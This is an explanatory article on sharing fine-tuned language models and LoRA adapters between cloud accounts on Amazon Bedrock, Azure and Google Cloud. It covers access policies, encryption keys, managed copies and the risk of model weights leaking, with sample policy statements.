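# Sharing custom fine-tuned models across cloud accounts: access controls and the risk of weight leakage

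## What is shared when one cloud account gives another a fine-tuned model?

Many organisations adapt a general AI model to their work by training it further on their own data, such as support conversations, contracts, source code or medical notes. Much of this work is done on computers rented from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. The provider keeps each customer's files, permissions and bills in a separate unit, which AWS calls an account. When someone outside that account needs the model, such as a production team that wants to offer it to customers or a partner that has paid to use it, the owner account, which holds the model, has to give a recipient account access. This access can range from permission to send the model questions to a full copy of its files.

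### The model and the part the owner added

A language model is stored as a very large collection of numbers called weights, which are set during training and determine how the model behaves. Most weights are arranged in matrices, rectangular grids of numbers that the model multiplies its input by at each layer. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. The weights are stored with some smaller files, such as a configuration that describes the model's layout, and often with a container image, which packages the software that runs the model. Any stored file that is part of a model is called a model artefact.

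Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so most organisations start with a base model, a general model that somebody else has trained, and fine-tune it by continuing the training on examples of their own task. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, and the resulting model is as large as the base model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a serious obstacle for GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion weights, because each version fine-tuned this way took up another 350 gigabytes.

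Their method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the base model fixed and trains a small set of added weights, the adapter. Take one weight matrix W with d_out rows and d_in columns. In the notation of Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, LoRA replaces it with

W + (a/r)BA

Here B has d_out rows and r columns, A has r rows and d_in columns, and a is a fixed scaling number. The product BA has the same shape as W, but because the rank r is small, B and A together have far fewer entries than W. Training changes only B and A. B starts as all zeros, so the adapted model is identical to the base model at first and diverges from it during training.

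A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16,777,216 weights. A rank-16 adapter for it consists of two smaller matrices, A and B, with 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers each. The total is 131,072, or 1/128 of the number in the full matrix. In general, a rank-r adapter for a matrix with d_in inputs and d_out outputs has r(d_in + d_out) numbers. At two bytes per number, the adapter takes up about 260 kilobytes and the full matrix about 34 megabytes.

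A whole adapter repeats this over many matrices. Tan and colleagues estimate that a rank-16 adapter on all the linear layers of a 7-billion-weight model contains about 40 million numbers, or some 80 megabytes at two bytes each. Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on GPT-3 and adapted only two kinds of matrix, which cut the file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred customised models then needed about 354 gigabytes, including the base model they shared, compared with 35 terabytes for full fine-tuning.

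An adapter's small size saves storage but also makes it easy to leak. The adapter contains everything that fine-tuning changed in the weights, in a file that anyone can copy in seconds. Anyone who has both the adapter and the same base model has the owner's model, and some base models, such as Meta's Llama models, can be downloaded by anybody. If the provider keeps the base model to itself, a leaked adapter is much harder to run, but it may still reveal some of its training data, since adapters can memorise details of individual examples. Tan and colleagues note that people already publish adapters on model hubs and exchange them with others who have the same base model, and that the adapters are often trained on data whose owners would not publish it.

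Merging the adapter into the base model does not hide it. Hu and colleagues explain that an operator can add the adapter to the base weights, store the sum as an ordinary matrix, and later recover the base weights by subtracting the adapter. Similarly, anyone who has the merged model and its public base model can subtract the base to recover the owner's changes, apart from rounding error. When the base model is open, the merged files therefore expose as much as the adapter does, though they take longer to copy.

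### The account as a boundary

An account contains everything a customer creates in it, including stored files, databases and running machines. It is also a security boundary. By default, AWS allows no access between accounts, even when they belong to the same company, so a customer who wants to share something must explicitly allow it.

Microsoft treats the Azure subscription as the equivalent of an AWS account, since customers create, manage and pay for resources within it. The closest unit on Google Cloud is the project, though the match is rough. Google Cloud's *About resource hierarchy* places projects under optional folders and, at the top, an organisation. Microsoft's *Azure for Google Cloud Professionals* compares a project to a subscription for billing and quotas, but says that in practice it works more like a resource group, a smaller container inside a subscription.

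| Provider | Closest unit to an account | What sits above it |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Account | Organisational units and an organisation, if the customer sets them up |
| Azure | Subscription | Management groups and a Microsoft Entra tenant |
| Google Cloud | Project | Optional folders and an organisation |

These differences affect who counts as an outsider. An AWS account can have its own users and roles (identities that people or programs take on temporarily). Azure users belong to an Entra tenant, a directory that can serve many subscriptions, so two subscriptions of one company may well have the same users. On Google Cloud, permissions granted on a folder also apply to every project in it and to the resources in those projects. Google Cloud says that an administrator must also check the permissions on everything above a model to learn who can reach it.

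### Why organisations share across accounts

Companies split their work across accounts, which AWS recommends as a way to contain threats, limit how many people can reach sensitive data, keep teams from interfering with each other, and let an auditor look at a single account that holds everything subject to payment-card rules. This separation becomes a problem when one team builds a model and a team in another account has to run it.

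Organizations commonly share fine-tuned models between cloud accounts. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *How to configure cross-account model deployment using Amazon Bedrock Custom Model Import* (2025) describes a research team that fine-tunes models and a hosting team that deploys them in its own development, staging and production environments. Some corporate groups also give each subsidiary its own account. AWS points out that this can make the subsidiary easier to sell later. After a sale, a model the group had shared with the subsidiary may end up with another company.

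When separate companies share a model, they have no common management, and the owner depends on a contract for whatever the permission system cannot enforce. For example, a supplier may build models for many clients, each with its own subscription. Microsoft has described a set-up for passing a fine-tuned model between workspaces in different subscriptions.

### How one account lets another in

Cloud providers record permissions in policies, and AWS's *Identity-based policies and resource-based policies* describes two kinds. Administrators attach an identity policy to a user, group or role to list what that identity may do. They attach a resource policy to a resource, such as a storage folder (a "bucket") or an encryption key, to list who may use it and how. Within a single account, permission in either policy is enough, unless some other rule explicitly forbids the request. For a request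 between accounts, both the recipient's identity policy and the owner's resource policy must allow it.

AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic* gives the example of Carlos, a developer who has a role in one account and wants to save a file to a bucket in another. AWS evaluates the request once in each account and allows it only if both evaluations allow it. Carlos first names the wrong bucket, one for production logs, and the request fails because his role's policy denies him access to any log bucket. He then names the production bucket he had meant to use, and the request succeeds because his role's policy and the bucket's policy both allow it. The bucket's policy lets him create and edit files there but not delete them.

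The recipient's agreement matters as well as the owner's, because outside resources carry risks. AWS's *Allowing users in other accounts to use a KMS key* (2026) warns that a malicious user might offer someone an encryption key to learn about them or their account. A company may also not want its staff to send data to systems it does not control.

However, not every cloud requires both accounts to consent. On Google Cloud, a role on the resource is enough unless a rule blocks access. One such rule is the principal access boundary policy, which, according to Google Cloud, restricts the resources a given set of users is eligible to access. A recipient organisation can use it to block its own staff's access, but if it has set no such limit, the owner's grant takes effect without any action by the recipient. In Azure, an administrator assigns a role to the outside user or service, for a single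 resource or a scope as broad as a whole subscription.

On AWS, the owner also has to decide whether a resource policy should name the recipient's whole account or one role in it. If an encryption key's policy names the whole account, the recipient's administrators can pass the permission on to any user or role, according to AWS. If it names one role, they cannot, but the owner has to edit the policy every time the recipient wants to add someone. Alternatively, the owner can create a role in its own account and let outsiders assume it. They receive temporary credentials for everything that role can access, which may be much more than one model.

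Encryption adds a separate access control. Providers encrypt stored files, and a customer can choose to control the key instead of leaving it to the provider. This is called a customer managed key, and it has its own access policy. AWS's *How to use KMS and IAM to enable independent security controls* gives an example in which one team manages a storage bucket and another manages the key. If the storage team mistakenly opens the bucket to the wrong people, they still cannot read the files because they don't have permission to use the key. An owner who shares an encrypted model must therefore usually give the recipient permission to use the key too. Once the recipient has decrypted the weights and saved an unencrypted copy elsewhere, changing the key's policy has no effect on that copy.

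### Three levels of access

Policies settle who gets in. What they get once inside varies a great deal, and falls into three levels.

**Query access** is permission to send inputs to a model and read its outputs without getting a copy of the model, which keeps running under the owner's control. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI access control with IAM* lists a specific permission for this on Vertex AI, its machine-learning platform. This permission lets a program get predictions from a running model but not control it. Exporting a model takes a different permission. The ready-made administrator role includes both, so an owner in a hurry could easily grant export to someone who only needs to query the model. Google Cloud recommends that customers write their own, narrower roles because the ready-made ones often include more permissions than anyone needs.

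A **managed copy** is a copy of the model that the cloud provider stores and runs for the recipient, who does not receive its files. Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for running and customising models, uses managed copies. According to AWS's *Share a model for another account to use*, the owner shares a custom model and the recipient account then copies it within the service. The recipient no longer relies on the owner to keep a model running, but the provider still holds the weights.

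**File access** is permission to read or download the model artefacts. With the complete files, the recipient can run the model on any suitable machine, fine-tune it again, study the weights and send it unlimited queries without the owner seeing them. A recipient with only the adapter also needs the base model to do any of this. People use "sharing" for all three levels, so an owner who agrees to "share the model" without asking which one is meant may give away far more than it intended.

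### Who else might end up with the model

The recipient may use the model in ways the agreement doesn't allow. A client allowed to download a model for one project could use it in another or pass it to a contractor. Policies and keys don't prevent this, because the owner has allowed the download. Misuse is harder when the recipient can only query the model, but the recipient could still collect answers over time and train a substitute model on them (model extraction).

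Other people in the recipient account are a less obvious concern. The owner may have dealt with only one engineering team, but a permission that names the whole account lets that account's administrators choose who uses the model. The recipient's own permission rules also apply to a managed copy or downloaded files once they arrive. If those rules are loose, staff outside the project can use the model, and the owner would probably never know.

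An outsider may steal credentials, the passwords, keys and tokens used to identify cloud users. The thief then has the real user's permissions, and requiring both accounts to consent to sharing doesn't help because both have already approved that identity. Sharing also gives a thief a second account to target, so an owner that guards its own account carefully can still lose the model through a partner that does not. Cancelling the credentials makes the theft useless if the stolen identity had only query access, but it cannot recover files the thief has already downloaded.

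The last party is another customer of the same cloud provider, who may have no connection with either side. AWS describes the resources in different accounts as logically isolated, meaning that the provider's systems keep them apart even though many customers use the same services. A flaw in those systems could let one customer reach another's model even though no policy permits it. Owners face this risk as soon as they put a model in the cloud, even before they share it. Granting only query access or a managed copy doesn't remove the risk, because the provider still stores the files in both cases.

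## How do managed services share a model without handing over its files?

A managed service stores and runs a customer's fine-tuned model, and the customer calls the model by name without handling any files. To share the model, the owner asks the provider to make it available in a second account, and the provider moves the weights within its own systems. Amazon Bedrock, Azure and Google Cloud all offer some form of this. They differ a good deal in who may receive a model and what else the recipient can access, and their documentation is inconsistent in places about what works.

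### Sharing a model on Amazon Bedrock

According to AWS's *Encryption of custom models*, a fine-tuning job on Bedrock writes the training metrics to the customer's own storage bucket and the model artefacts to a bucket that AWS controls. By default, the customer can use the new model only in the account and Region (a geographic area where AWS runs data centres) where it created the model. AWS added a way to share these models with other accounts on 1 August 2024.

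Both accounts must belong to the same organisation, the structure that puts a customer's AWS accounts under common management. AWS's *Fulfill prerequisites to share models* requires the customer to create an organisation and enable resource sharing for it through AWS Resource Access Manager, a service that tracks what one account shares with others. The organisation then invites the recipient account, whose administrator must accept. An owner should plan on these prerequisites, which are stricter than AWS's 2024 change log entry. That entry mentions sharing with other accounts and with the customer's organisation, which could suggest that any AWS account will do.

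This rule barely affects a company moving a model from its research account to its production account, but it is a serious obstacle for two separate companies. An AWS account can belong to only one organisation at a time, so a partner that already has its own organisation would have to open a new account and add it to the owner's. The owner's administrators could then limit what that account does.

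The role that shares the model needs two groups of permissions. The first lets it create, change, list and delete shares in Resource Access Manager, and add models or accounts to them. The second covers Bedrock. The most important permission in this group is `bedrock:PutResourcePolicy`, which lets the role attach a resource policy to a model. AWS requires consent from both accounts, and the owner gives its consent through this policy. AWS also offers ready-made policies with full access to each service, but a role with those can share every custom model in the account. The narrower version lists each model by its ARN (Amazon Resource Name, a unique identifier). AWS's sample text has a placeholder for a base model there, which the administrator must replace with the custom model's ARN.

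The owner can then share the model from the Bedrock website or with a `CreateResourceShare` request, according to AWS's *Share a model with another account*. The website has a field for the recipient's account ID but none for a role, so the whole account receives the share.

After the recipient accepts the share in Resource Access Manager, the model appears in its list of custom models, but the recipient can't query the model until it has copied it into a Region. To do this, it sends Bedrock a `CreateModelCopyJob` request in the Region where it wants to run the model. AWS's *Copy a model to a Region* lists two required fields, the ARN of the source model and a name for the copy, and some optional ones, including an encryption key. Bedrock copies the model in the background, and the finished copy appears among the recipient's own models, marked as shared.

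The copying role needs permission to start copy jobs and check on them. The sample policy in AWS's *Fulfill prerequisites to copy models* (2026) also limits which Regions the role may copy into. This limit is in the recipient's identity policy, so the recipient's administrators can remove it. An owner that has promised to keep a model inside the European Union can't rely on this limit unless the organisation's administrators impose it on every account.

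None of these steps gives the recipient a file. The recipient doesn't get the training data either, because Bedrock doesn't keep it after the fine-tuning job ends. However, AWS warns that a fine-tuned model can repeat some of that data in its answers. The owner can delete the share later, but the recipient may already have its copy of the model.

### Few Bedrock models qualify

The feature supports far fewer models than its description suggests. AWS's *Supported Regions and models for model sharing* lists only two base models, Amazon's Titan Multimodal Embeddings G1 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, whose custom versions a customer can share. *Supported Regions and models for model copy* lists 13, including Amazon's Nova models and several of Meta's Llama models. A customer who has fine-tuned one of these Llama models can therefore copy it to another Region within the same account, but cannot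 share it with a second account.

Claude 3 Haiku has since reached its end of life in all six Regions from which customers could share custom versions of it. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* gives the date as 10 September 2026 in five of them and 13 November 2026 in the sixth, Mumbai. After a model's end-of-life date, requests to it fail unless the customer has a private arrangement with the model's developer. AWS told customers to move their customised deployments to another model before then.

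Unless AWS has extended the list of shareable models since June 2026, only Titan Multimodal Embeddings G1 remains. This model converts text and images into lists of numbers that a search system can compare. It does not write text, so an organisation that has fine-tuned a chatbot or document summariser on Bedrock probably cannot share it this way.

An organisation can create a role in its own account and let the recipient assume it to query the model there without receiving a copy. It can also train the model elsewhere and bring it into each account with Custom Model Import, the method in HKU SPACE AI Hub's guide. That method starts from model files in a storage bucket, so anyone with access to those files can copy the weights.

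### Keys and grants on Bedrock

Bedrock encrypts every custom model. By default it uses keys that belong to AWS, which the customer cannot see, manage or audit, and the owner can then share a model without any further step. If the owner has chosen a customer managed key, it must also let the recipient's copying role decrypt with that key. It does so by adding a statement like this one to the key's policy:

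```
{
  "Sid": "LetProductionCopyModel",
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::444455556666:role/ModelCopier"},
  "Action": "kms:Decrypt",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {"StringLike":
    {"kms:ViaService": "bedrock.us-east-1.amazonaws.com"}}
}
```

- `Sid` is a label for the administrator's convenience and has no effect on access.
- `Effect` makes this a permission. The alternative is `Deny`.
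- `Principal` is the identity that receives the permission, here a role called ModelCopier in the recipient account, whose number is 444455556666.
- `Action` is what the role may do. It may decrypt with the key, but may not encrypt with it or change its policy.
- `Resource` looks alarming with its asterisk, but in a key policy the asterisk means only the key to which the policy belongs.
- `Condition` restricts the permission to requests that reach the key through Bedrock in one Region, us-east-1. An owner can list several Regions or use a wildcard.

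The recipient's administrators also have to allow the role to use this key.

The `kms:ViaService` condition is optional, but AWS recommends it. Without it, the role could send decryption requests directly to AWS Key Management Service (KMS), which holds the keys. If the owner had also used the key for other data, such as training files, anyone with the role and an encrypted copy of those files could read them. The condition blocks these direct requests, but it doesn't limit the key to one model. If several shared models use the same key, the statement covers all of them, so a separate key for each shared model is safer.

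Permission to decrypt doesn't give the recipient the weights. When Bedrock encrypts a custom model, it also stores a small piece of encrypted text with the model. When a role tries to use the model, Bedrock checks whether that role may decrypt this text. A role without permission to use the encryption key fails the check, even if every other policy allows it to use the model.

The recipient can encrypt the copy with its own customer managed key. That key's policy must then allow the copying role to look up the key's details, generate data keys, decrypt, and create grants. Roles that will only query the copy need only the decrypt permission. If the recipient doesn't choose a key, Bedrock uses one of AWS's keys. The owner's key doesn't have to protect the copy in either case, so an owner that wants the recipient to use a particular kind of key has to put that in an agreement.

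Grants allow Bedrock to use a customer's key when no user is present. Through a grant, one identity gives another permission to use a single key, separately from the key's policy. When a customer picks a customer managed key for a fine-tuning or copy job, Bedrock requests a primary grant on that key from KMS. This grant lets Bedrock check that the key is valid, generate the data keys that encrypt the model artefacts, and decrypt those data keys later. The primary grant lasts as long as the model is in use, and Bedrock retires it when someone deletes the model.

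The primary grant also lets Bedrock create secondary grants, each of which carries only some of the same permissions and lasts for a single job. Bedrock needs its own permission because a copy job can run long after the person who started it has logged off. It retires the secondary grant as soon as the job ends. The recipient's copying role has only `kms:Decrypt` on the owner's key, so it cannot create further grants on that key.

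A customer managed key also lets the customer track Bedrock's requests to KMS in CloudTrail, AWS's log of activity in an account. A customer that relies on AWS's own keys gets no such record. AWS's sample log entry, for a job started by a role called RoleForModelCopy, records the role, the key, the time and the four operations in the new grant, and lists Bedrock as the service that made the request.

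### Deploying to another subscription on Azure

Microsoft charges nothing to store a fine-tuned model on Azure, but nobody can query the model until someone deploys it, which starts an hourly charge. The simplest way to share the model is to create a deployment in the recipient's subscription that runs the owner's model.

Microsoft's deployment guide explains how to deploy a fine-tuned model in a different Azure subscription from the one where its owner keeps it. A program sends the destination subscription a request that names the model and includes a `source` field, which identifies the subscription, resource group and Azure OpenAI resource where the model is kept. (Azure OpenAI is the Azure service that runs OpenAI's models, and customers create resources within it.) The request also carries an access token, a temporary credential that proves the caller's identity. The caller must have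 access to both subscriptions and the right to create deployments, which comes with the Foundry Owner role in Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building with AI models. The ordinary Foundry User role lets people train a model there but not deploy it. The destination region must also support fine-tuning.

On Bedrock, a role in the owner account shares the model and a role in the recipient account copies it, and neither needs access to the other's account. On Azure, a single identity with rights in both subscriptions handles the whole process. This takes fewer steps, but anyone who steals that identity's credentials can access both subscriptions.

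According to a Microsoft moderator on the company's support forum, Azure customers can deploy a fine-tuned model to another subscription through the API, the interface through which software sends requests to Azure. The moderator was replying to Sangle (2025), who reported in *How to deploy fine-tuned model in AI foundry to other subscriptions* being able to deploy a fine-tuned model only within its own subscription. The moderator said that Foundry could not deploy a model to another subscription directly "using the portal UI", meaning the website. Microsoft's deployment guide is consistent with this answer, since it directs customers to the API for deployments that the portal can't handle.

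The moderator's answer also leaves out direct deployment and recommends copying the model first. For customers who can't use the copy feature, it suggests training the model again in the second subscription, which costs money and is unnecessary when direct deployment is available. The deployment guide is more reliable here because it includes working code for the request.

### Copying a model on Azure

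*What's New in Azure AI Foundry Fine-tuning* (Muralidharan, 2025) announced in August 2025 a feature that copies a checkpoint to another region or subscription. A checkpoint is a complete version of the model saved at the end of a pass through the training data. Both subscriptions must belong to the same Entra tenant, and the feature works only through the API. The recipient can deploy the copy or fine-tune it further, and the copy remains even if the owner deletes the original.

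Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* still labels the copy feature a preview. The destination must already have run at least one fine-tuning job, and it must keep public network access on while the owner sends the copy request. A company with strict network rules may not allow that access.

To set up the permissions, the customer creates a managed identity, which is an account for software whose credentials Azure manages. An administrator gives this identity the Foundry User role on the destination resource, then assigns the identity to the source resource. The moderator who answered Sangle described a different procedure, in which the source presents an authorisation token issued by the destination. Microsoft's guide doesn't include this step, so an administrator should follow the guide instead.

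In this arrangement the owner pushes the model to the recipient, whereas on Bedrock the recipient pulls it. Pushing benefits the owner because the recipient needs no rights on the source resource and receives only the checkpoint the owner sends. However, the recipient takes on a risk because it has to grant a role on its own resource to an identity attached to someone else's.

The copy keeps its source name but does not appear in the portal or in the API's list of checkpoints. Someone reviewing the recipient subscription in the portal would miss it, and anyone who wants to use it has to know its exact name.

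### Azure across tenants

Two separate companies normally have separate Entra tenants, so they can't use the copy feature, but they may be able to use direct deployment. Microsoft's guide describes a cross-tenant request that includes a token from the destination tenant and, in a separate header, one from the source tenant. The account that obtains the tokens should have the Cognitive Services OpenAI Contributor role on both resources. In practice, one company usually has to invite the other's user into its directory as a guest. The role applies to the whole Azure OpenAI resource, so an owner with several fine-tuned models in one resource should first move the one it wants to share into a separate resource.

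At least one customer, Michele Zanotti, could not deploy a model across tenants, and reported a LinkedAuthorizationFailed error in an undated Microsoft Q&A thread. According to the error message, Zanotti's identity had permission to read the model, but the destination tenant was not authorised to access the subscription that held it. Microsoft suggested checking the user's permissions and any firewall, and promised to look into other restrictions between tenants.

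A missing second token would explain the error message better than missing permissions. According to the message, the permission was in place and only the tenant lacked authorisation, which the second token is meant to supply. But this is a guess, because the thread doesn't show the request that Zanotti sent. Direct deployment is clearly documented between subscriptions of one tenant. It is also documented between tenants, but given this unexplained failure, an owner should test it before promising a partner a model.

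### What moves between Azure subscriptions

Microsoft fine-tunes with LoRA, so the customer's part of the model is a small adapter file. Azure probably copies only this file between subscriptions, because Microsoft already runs the base model in the destination Region. An adapter for GPT-4.1 would be hard to use outside Azure because OpenAI does not release that model's weights. Foundry also offers fine-tuning of some models that anyone can download, such as Llama 3.3, and an adapter for one of those would work outside Azure.

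Neither the deployment request nor the copy request gives the customer this file. Microsoft's guide gives instructions for downloading only one file after training, a spreadsheet of metrics that includes the error and accuracy at each step.

The weights may still leave the area where the owner expects them to stay, because whoever deploys the model, which may be the recipient, chooses the deployment type. With the Standard type, Microsoft keeps data at rest and processing in the chosen Region. With the cheaper Global Standard type, Microsoft warns that it may temporarily store the custom weights outside the resource's geography. Microsoft deletes a deployment after 15 days without any queries. The stored model survives, but a recipient that relied on direct deployment then needs access to the owner's resource again to redeploy it.

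### Copying between projects on Google Cloud

Google Cloud has renamed Vertex AI the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, although many of its technical names and most forum posts still use the old wording. Each project has a Model Registry, a catalogue of its models. Google Cloud's *Copy a model in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Model Registry* recommends copying a good model to another project instead of retraining it there, because training is partly random and a second run on the same data is unlikely to produce an identical model.

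On Google Cloud, the recipient copies the model into its own project, but the owner must first grant access. The simpler method uses a service agent, an identity managed by Google Cloud that lets a service act on a customer's resources. The owner finds the destination project's service agent, adds it to the source project and gives it the Service Agent role. The recipient can then send a copy request to its own project with the full name of the source model.

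This lets the service agent export models from the entire source project, so an owner who meant to share one of ten models has opened up all ten. If the service can export a particular model's files, a recipient with the export permission may be able to get those files as well as a managed copy.

The second method uses a service account, an identity that the customer creates for its own software, which must belong to the destination project. The owner gives the account a role on the source project that includes the `aiplatform.models.export` permission, and the recipient authorises its service agent to obtain tokens for the account. Whoever starts the copy also needs permission to act as the account. This method takes longer to set up, but the owner can create a role with only the export permission, and the recipient can limit which of its staff may use the account. The permission still covers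 the whole source project, so an owner that wants to share only one model can first copy it into a project that holds nothing else and share it from there.

The copy does not inherit the original's version labels, evaluations, deployments or encryption settings. Whoever makes the copy picks a new key, either a Google-managed key or a customer-managed key in Google's Cloud KMS. As on Bedrock, an owner that protected the original with its own key cannot choose the key that protects the copy.

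### The conflict in Google's documentation

Google Cloud's *Method*, the reference page for the copy request, contradicts the guide. It says twice that the source model must be in the same project as the copy, which would allow copying only between regions within a project.

The same page undermines that statement. It says that an account entered in the optional service account field must belong to the destination project and have a role in the source project, which makes sense only if the two projects can be different. Google Cloud most likely added copying between projects later and never corrected the older sentences.

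Mkrtchian, in *Vertex AI model registry*, described a company that keeps all its models in one project and wanted to run them in another. The company could copy a custom model to the second project, but when it tried to deploy the model there directly from the first, Google Cloud returned an error that it could not find the model. This is only one report, but it agrees with the guide and with half of the reference page. Custom models can be copied between projects, and the recipient needs a copy before it can deploy one.

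Mkrtchian had also given each project's service account the Owner role in the other project. That is far more access than the guide requires, and it would let someone who broke into either project take over both. People often fix a permission error by granting more permissions until it disappears, and they seldom remove the excess afterward.

The two Google Cloud pages also differ on a smaller point, which is the role a customer's own service account needs. The reference page requires the Service Agent role, while the guide allows a custom role with only the export permission. An owner should try the custom role first and widen it only if the copy fails.

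### Which Google models a customer can copy

The guide applies to custom models, models made with AutoML (Google's tool for training a model without writing code) and what it calls large models. The one exception is that a customer cannot copy a custom model to another project if the model's container image comes from a third party.

It is less clear whether customers can copy tuned versions of Gemini, Google's own family of language models, which they may well use as the base for a chatbot on Google Cloud. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* shows that a tuning job registers its result under a name in the format the copy request expects. The customer can also protect the tuned model with a customer managed key. These details and the guide's mention of large models make it plausible that copying works for tuned Gemini models, but they don't establish it, because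 Google could still refuse to copy a model whose name has the right format. There is also no clear evidence on whether customers can export a tuned Gemini model's weights.

An owner can instead let the recipient query the model without giving them the export permission. A tuning job also creates an endpoint in the owner's project, an address where programs send queries, and the owner can grant the recipient's software access to it. The owner then pays to run the model or has to bill the recipient for it, and the recipient depends on the owner to keep it running.

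### How the three services compare

All three services can work for teams inside one company, although Bedrock's short list of models excludes most of what they would want to share. Separate companies have fewer choices, because Bedrock requires them to join one organisation and Azure's copy feature requires a common tenant. Google Cloud's guide lists neither condition, but its method gives the recipient export rights over a whole project.

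| | Amazon Bedrock | Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may be a recipient | An account in the same AWS organisation | Direct deployment: a subscription in the same tenant or, with two tokens, in another tenant. Copy: same tenant only | Any project to which the owner grants access |
| Which models | Titan Multimodal Embeddings G1 only, if the list has not changed since June 2026 | Fine-tuned Azure OpenAI models | AutoML and custom models, except those with third-party containers; tuned Gemini unconfirmed |
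| Permissions on the owner's side | Resource Access Manager permissions and `bedrock:PutResourcePolicy`; a key policy statement if the owner uses its own key | Direct deployment: access to the source for the identity that deploys. Copy: a managed identity assigned to the source | Export permission on the source project for the recipient's service agent or service account |
| Permissions on the recipient's side | Acceptance of the share; permission to run copy jobs and, if needed, to use the owner's key | Direct deployment: the right to create deployments. Copy: the Foundry User role for the managed identity | Permission to start the copy and, with a custom service account, to act as that account |
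| Is there a separate copy? | Yes, always | Only with the copy feature; direct deployment refers to the owner's stored model | Yes, always |
| Which key protects the copy? | AWS's key, or one the recipient chooses | Neither request includes a choice of key | Google's key, or one chosen at the time of copying |
| Can the recipient export the weights? | The sharing process includes no export | Neither process includes an export | Possibly, because copying requires the export permission; tuned Gemini unconfirmed |

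## How are the model files themselves shared?

Managed sharing features do not cover many fine-tuned models, so their owners have to give the recipient account permission to read the files. Bedrock's sharing feature, for example, excludes models that a team has trained on its own machines or on Amazon SageMaker, AWS's platform for training and running models. According to AWS's *Bridging the gap between development and production*, customers can share only models they fine-tuned inside Bedrock and must import any other custom model separately in each account.

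### Importing a model from another account's bucket

Bedrock's Custom Model Import feature reads model files from a bucket in S3, AWS's file storage service, and runs them as a managed model. It takes complete weights in the safetensors file format for designs such as Llama and Mistral. Salesforce uses it for its fine-tuned versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral. Prasad, Arora and colleagues explain in *How Amazon Bedrock Custom Model Import streamlined LLM deployment for Salesforce* that Salesforce's release system saves each new model to an S3 bucket and then asks Bedrock to fetch it, which required cross-account access to the bucket. The import adds five to seven minutes to a release that takes about an hour.

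HKU SPACE AI Hub's guide works through an example with two accounts. The research account, 111122223333, keeps its weights in a bucket called model-artifacts-111122223333. The hosting account, 777788889999, wants to run them on Bedrock, so it creates a role for Bedrock to use during the import. AWS's *Cross-account access to Amazon S3 bucket for custom model import jobs* uses the name ImportRole for this role. The set-up has four steps:

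1. The research account attaches a policy to the bucket that lets ImportRole read it.
2. The hosting account creates ImportRole, gives it permission to read the bucket, and allows Bedrock to assume it.
3. If the research account has encrypted the bucket with its own key, both accounts also allow ImportRole to decrypt with that key.
4. Someone in the hosting account starts the import job.

With the shorter role name, the bucket policy in step 1 could look like this:

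```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Sid": "HostingAccountReadsWeights",
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::777788889999:role/ImportRole"},
    "Resource": [
      "arn:aws:s3:::model-artifacts-111122223333",
      "arn:aws:s3:::model-artifacts-111122223333/*"
    ],
    "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:ListBucket"]
  }]
}
```

`s3:ListBucket` lets the role see the names of the files, and `s3:GetObject` lets it download them. The first `Resource` line covers the bucket, for listing, and the second covers everything inside it, for downloading. If the bucket holds five models, the role can read all five. An owner that wants to share only one can replace the final asterisk with that model's folder, for example `mistral-model-weights/*`. AWS's *Configure access to Amazon S3 buckets* suggests the `s3:prefix` condition for this, but S3 applies that condition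 to listing requests, so the folder in the `Resource` line is the reliable way to limit downloads.

In step 2, ImportRole gets an identity policy with the same two actions and the same bucket, plus one condition:

```
"Condition": {
  "StringEquals": {"aws:ResourceAccount": "111122223333"}
}
```

With this condition, the role can read the bucket only while account 111122223333 owns it. Without the condition, if the research team deleted the bucket and a stranger created a new one with the same name, an import job could load the stranger's model into the hosting team's production system.

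The condition protects the recipient but not the owner. It tests who owns the bucket, although AWS's page on bucket access misleadingly describes it as a limit on which account requests come from. Adding it to the bucket policy would not help an owner keep other accounts out, because the owner's own bucket always passes the test.

If the bucket is encrypted, the research account adds a statement to its key's policy that allows ImportRole to use `kms:Decrypt` and `kms:DescribeKey`, which looks up the key's details. The hosting account adds the same two actions to the role's identity policy. If the research team keeps old versions of its files, each version may have its own key, and AWS makes the customer responsible for tracking those keys.

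This decryption permission exposes more than the similar permission for a model shared inside Bedrock. S3 decrypts a file before sending it, so a role with permission to use both the bucket and the key receives readable weights.

The hosting team starts the job with a command that names ImportRole and the folder in the research account's bucket. When the guide came out in February 2025, cross-account imports worked only from the command line or the API, not on the Bedrock website. Bedrock then makes its own copy. According to AWS's *Encryption of imported custom models*, the hosting account has the same choice of encryption keys for this copy as for one shared within Bedrock.

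Administrators should be careful with AWS's instructions for this set-up. In several places the instructions refer to the bucket owner's account instead of the recipient's, and the sample account numbers change from one policy to the next.

### One role or the whole account

The research team could also name the whole hosting account in the bucket policy by changing the `Principal` line to `arn:aws:iam::777788889999:root`. AWS explains that "root" here covers the whole account, not just its most powerful login, the root user. The hosting administrators can therefore pass the permission on, as they could with a key.

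Whether the bucket policy names one role or the whole account matters later, when more people want the model. Suppose a data scientist in the hosting account wants to experiment with the weights in a notebook, and an administrator gives the data scientist's role permission to read the bucket. The download works if the bucket policy names the whole account, but fails if it names only ImportRole. The same goes for a contractor's role or a backup program that copies everything it can reach. Granting these permissions doesn't change the bucket policy, so the research team couldn't discover them by rereading it.

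As a compromise, the bucket policy in HKU SPACE AI Hub's guide names the whole hosting account but uses an `aws:PrincipalArn` condition to admit only roles whose ARN matches a pattern. The pattern ends in an asterisk, so it also matches any role in that account whose name begins the same way. A hosting administrator could create a second role with a slightly longer name and use it to read the weights. Deleting the asterisk prevents this.

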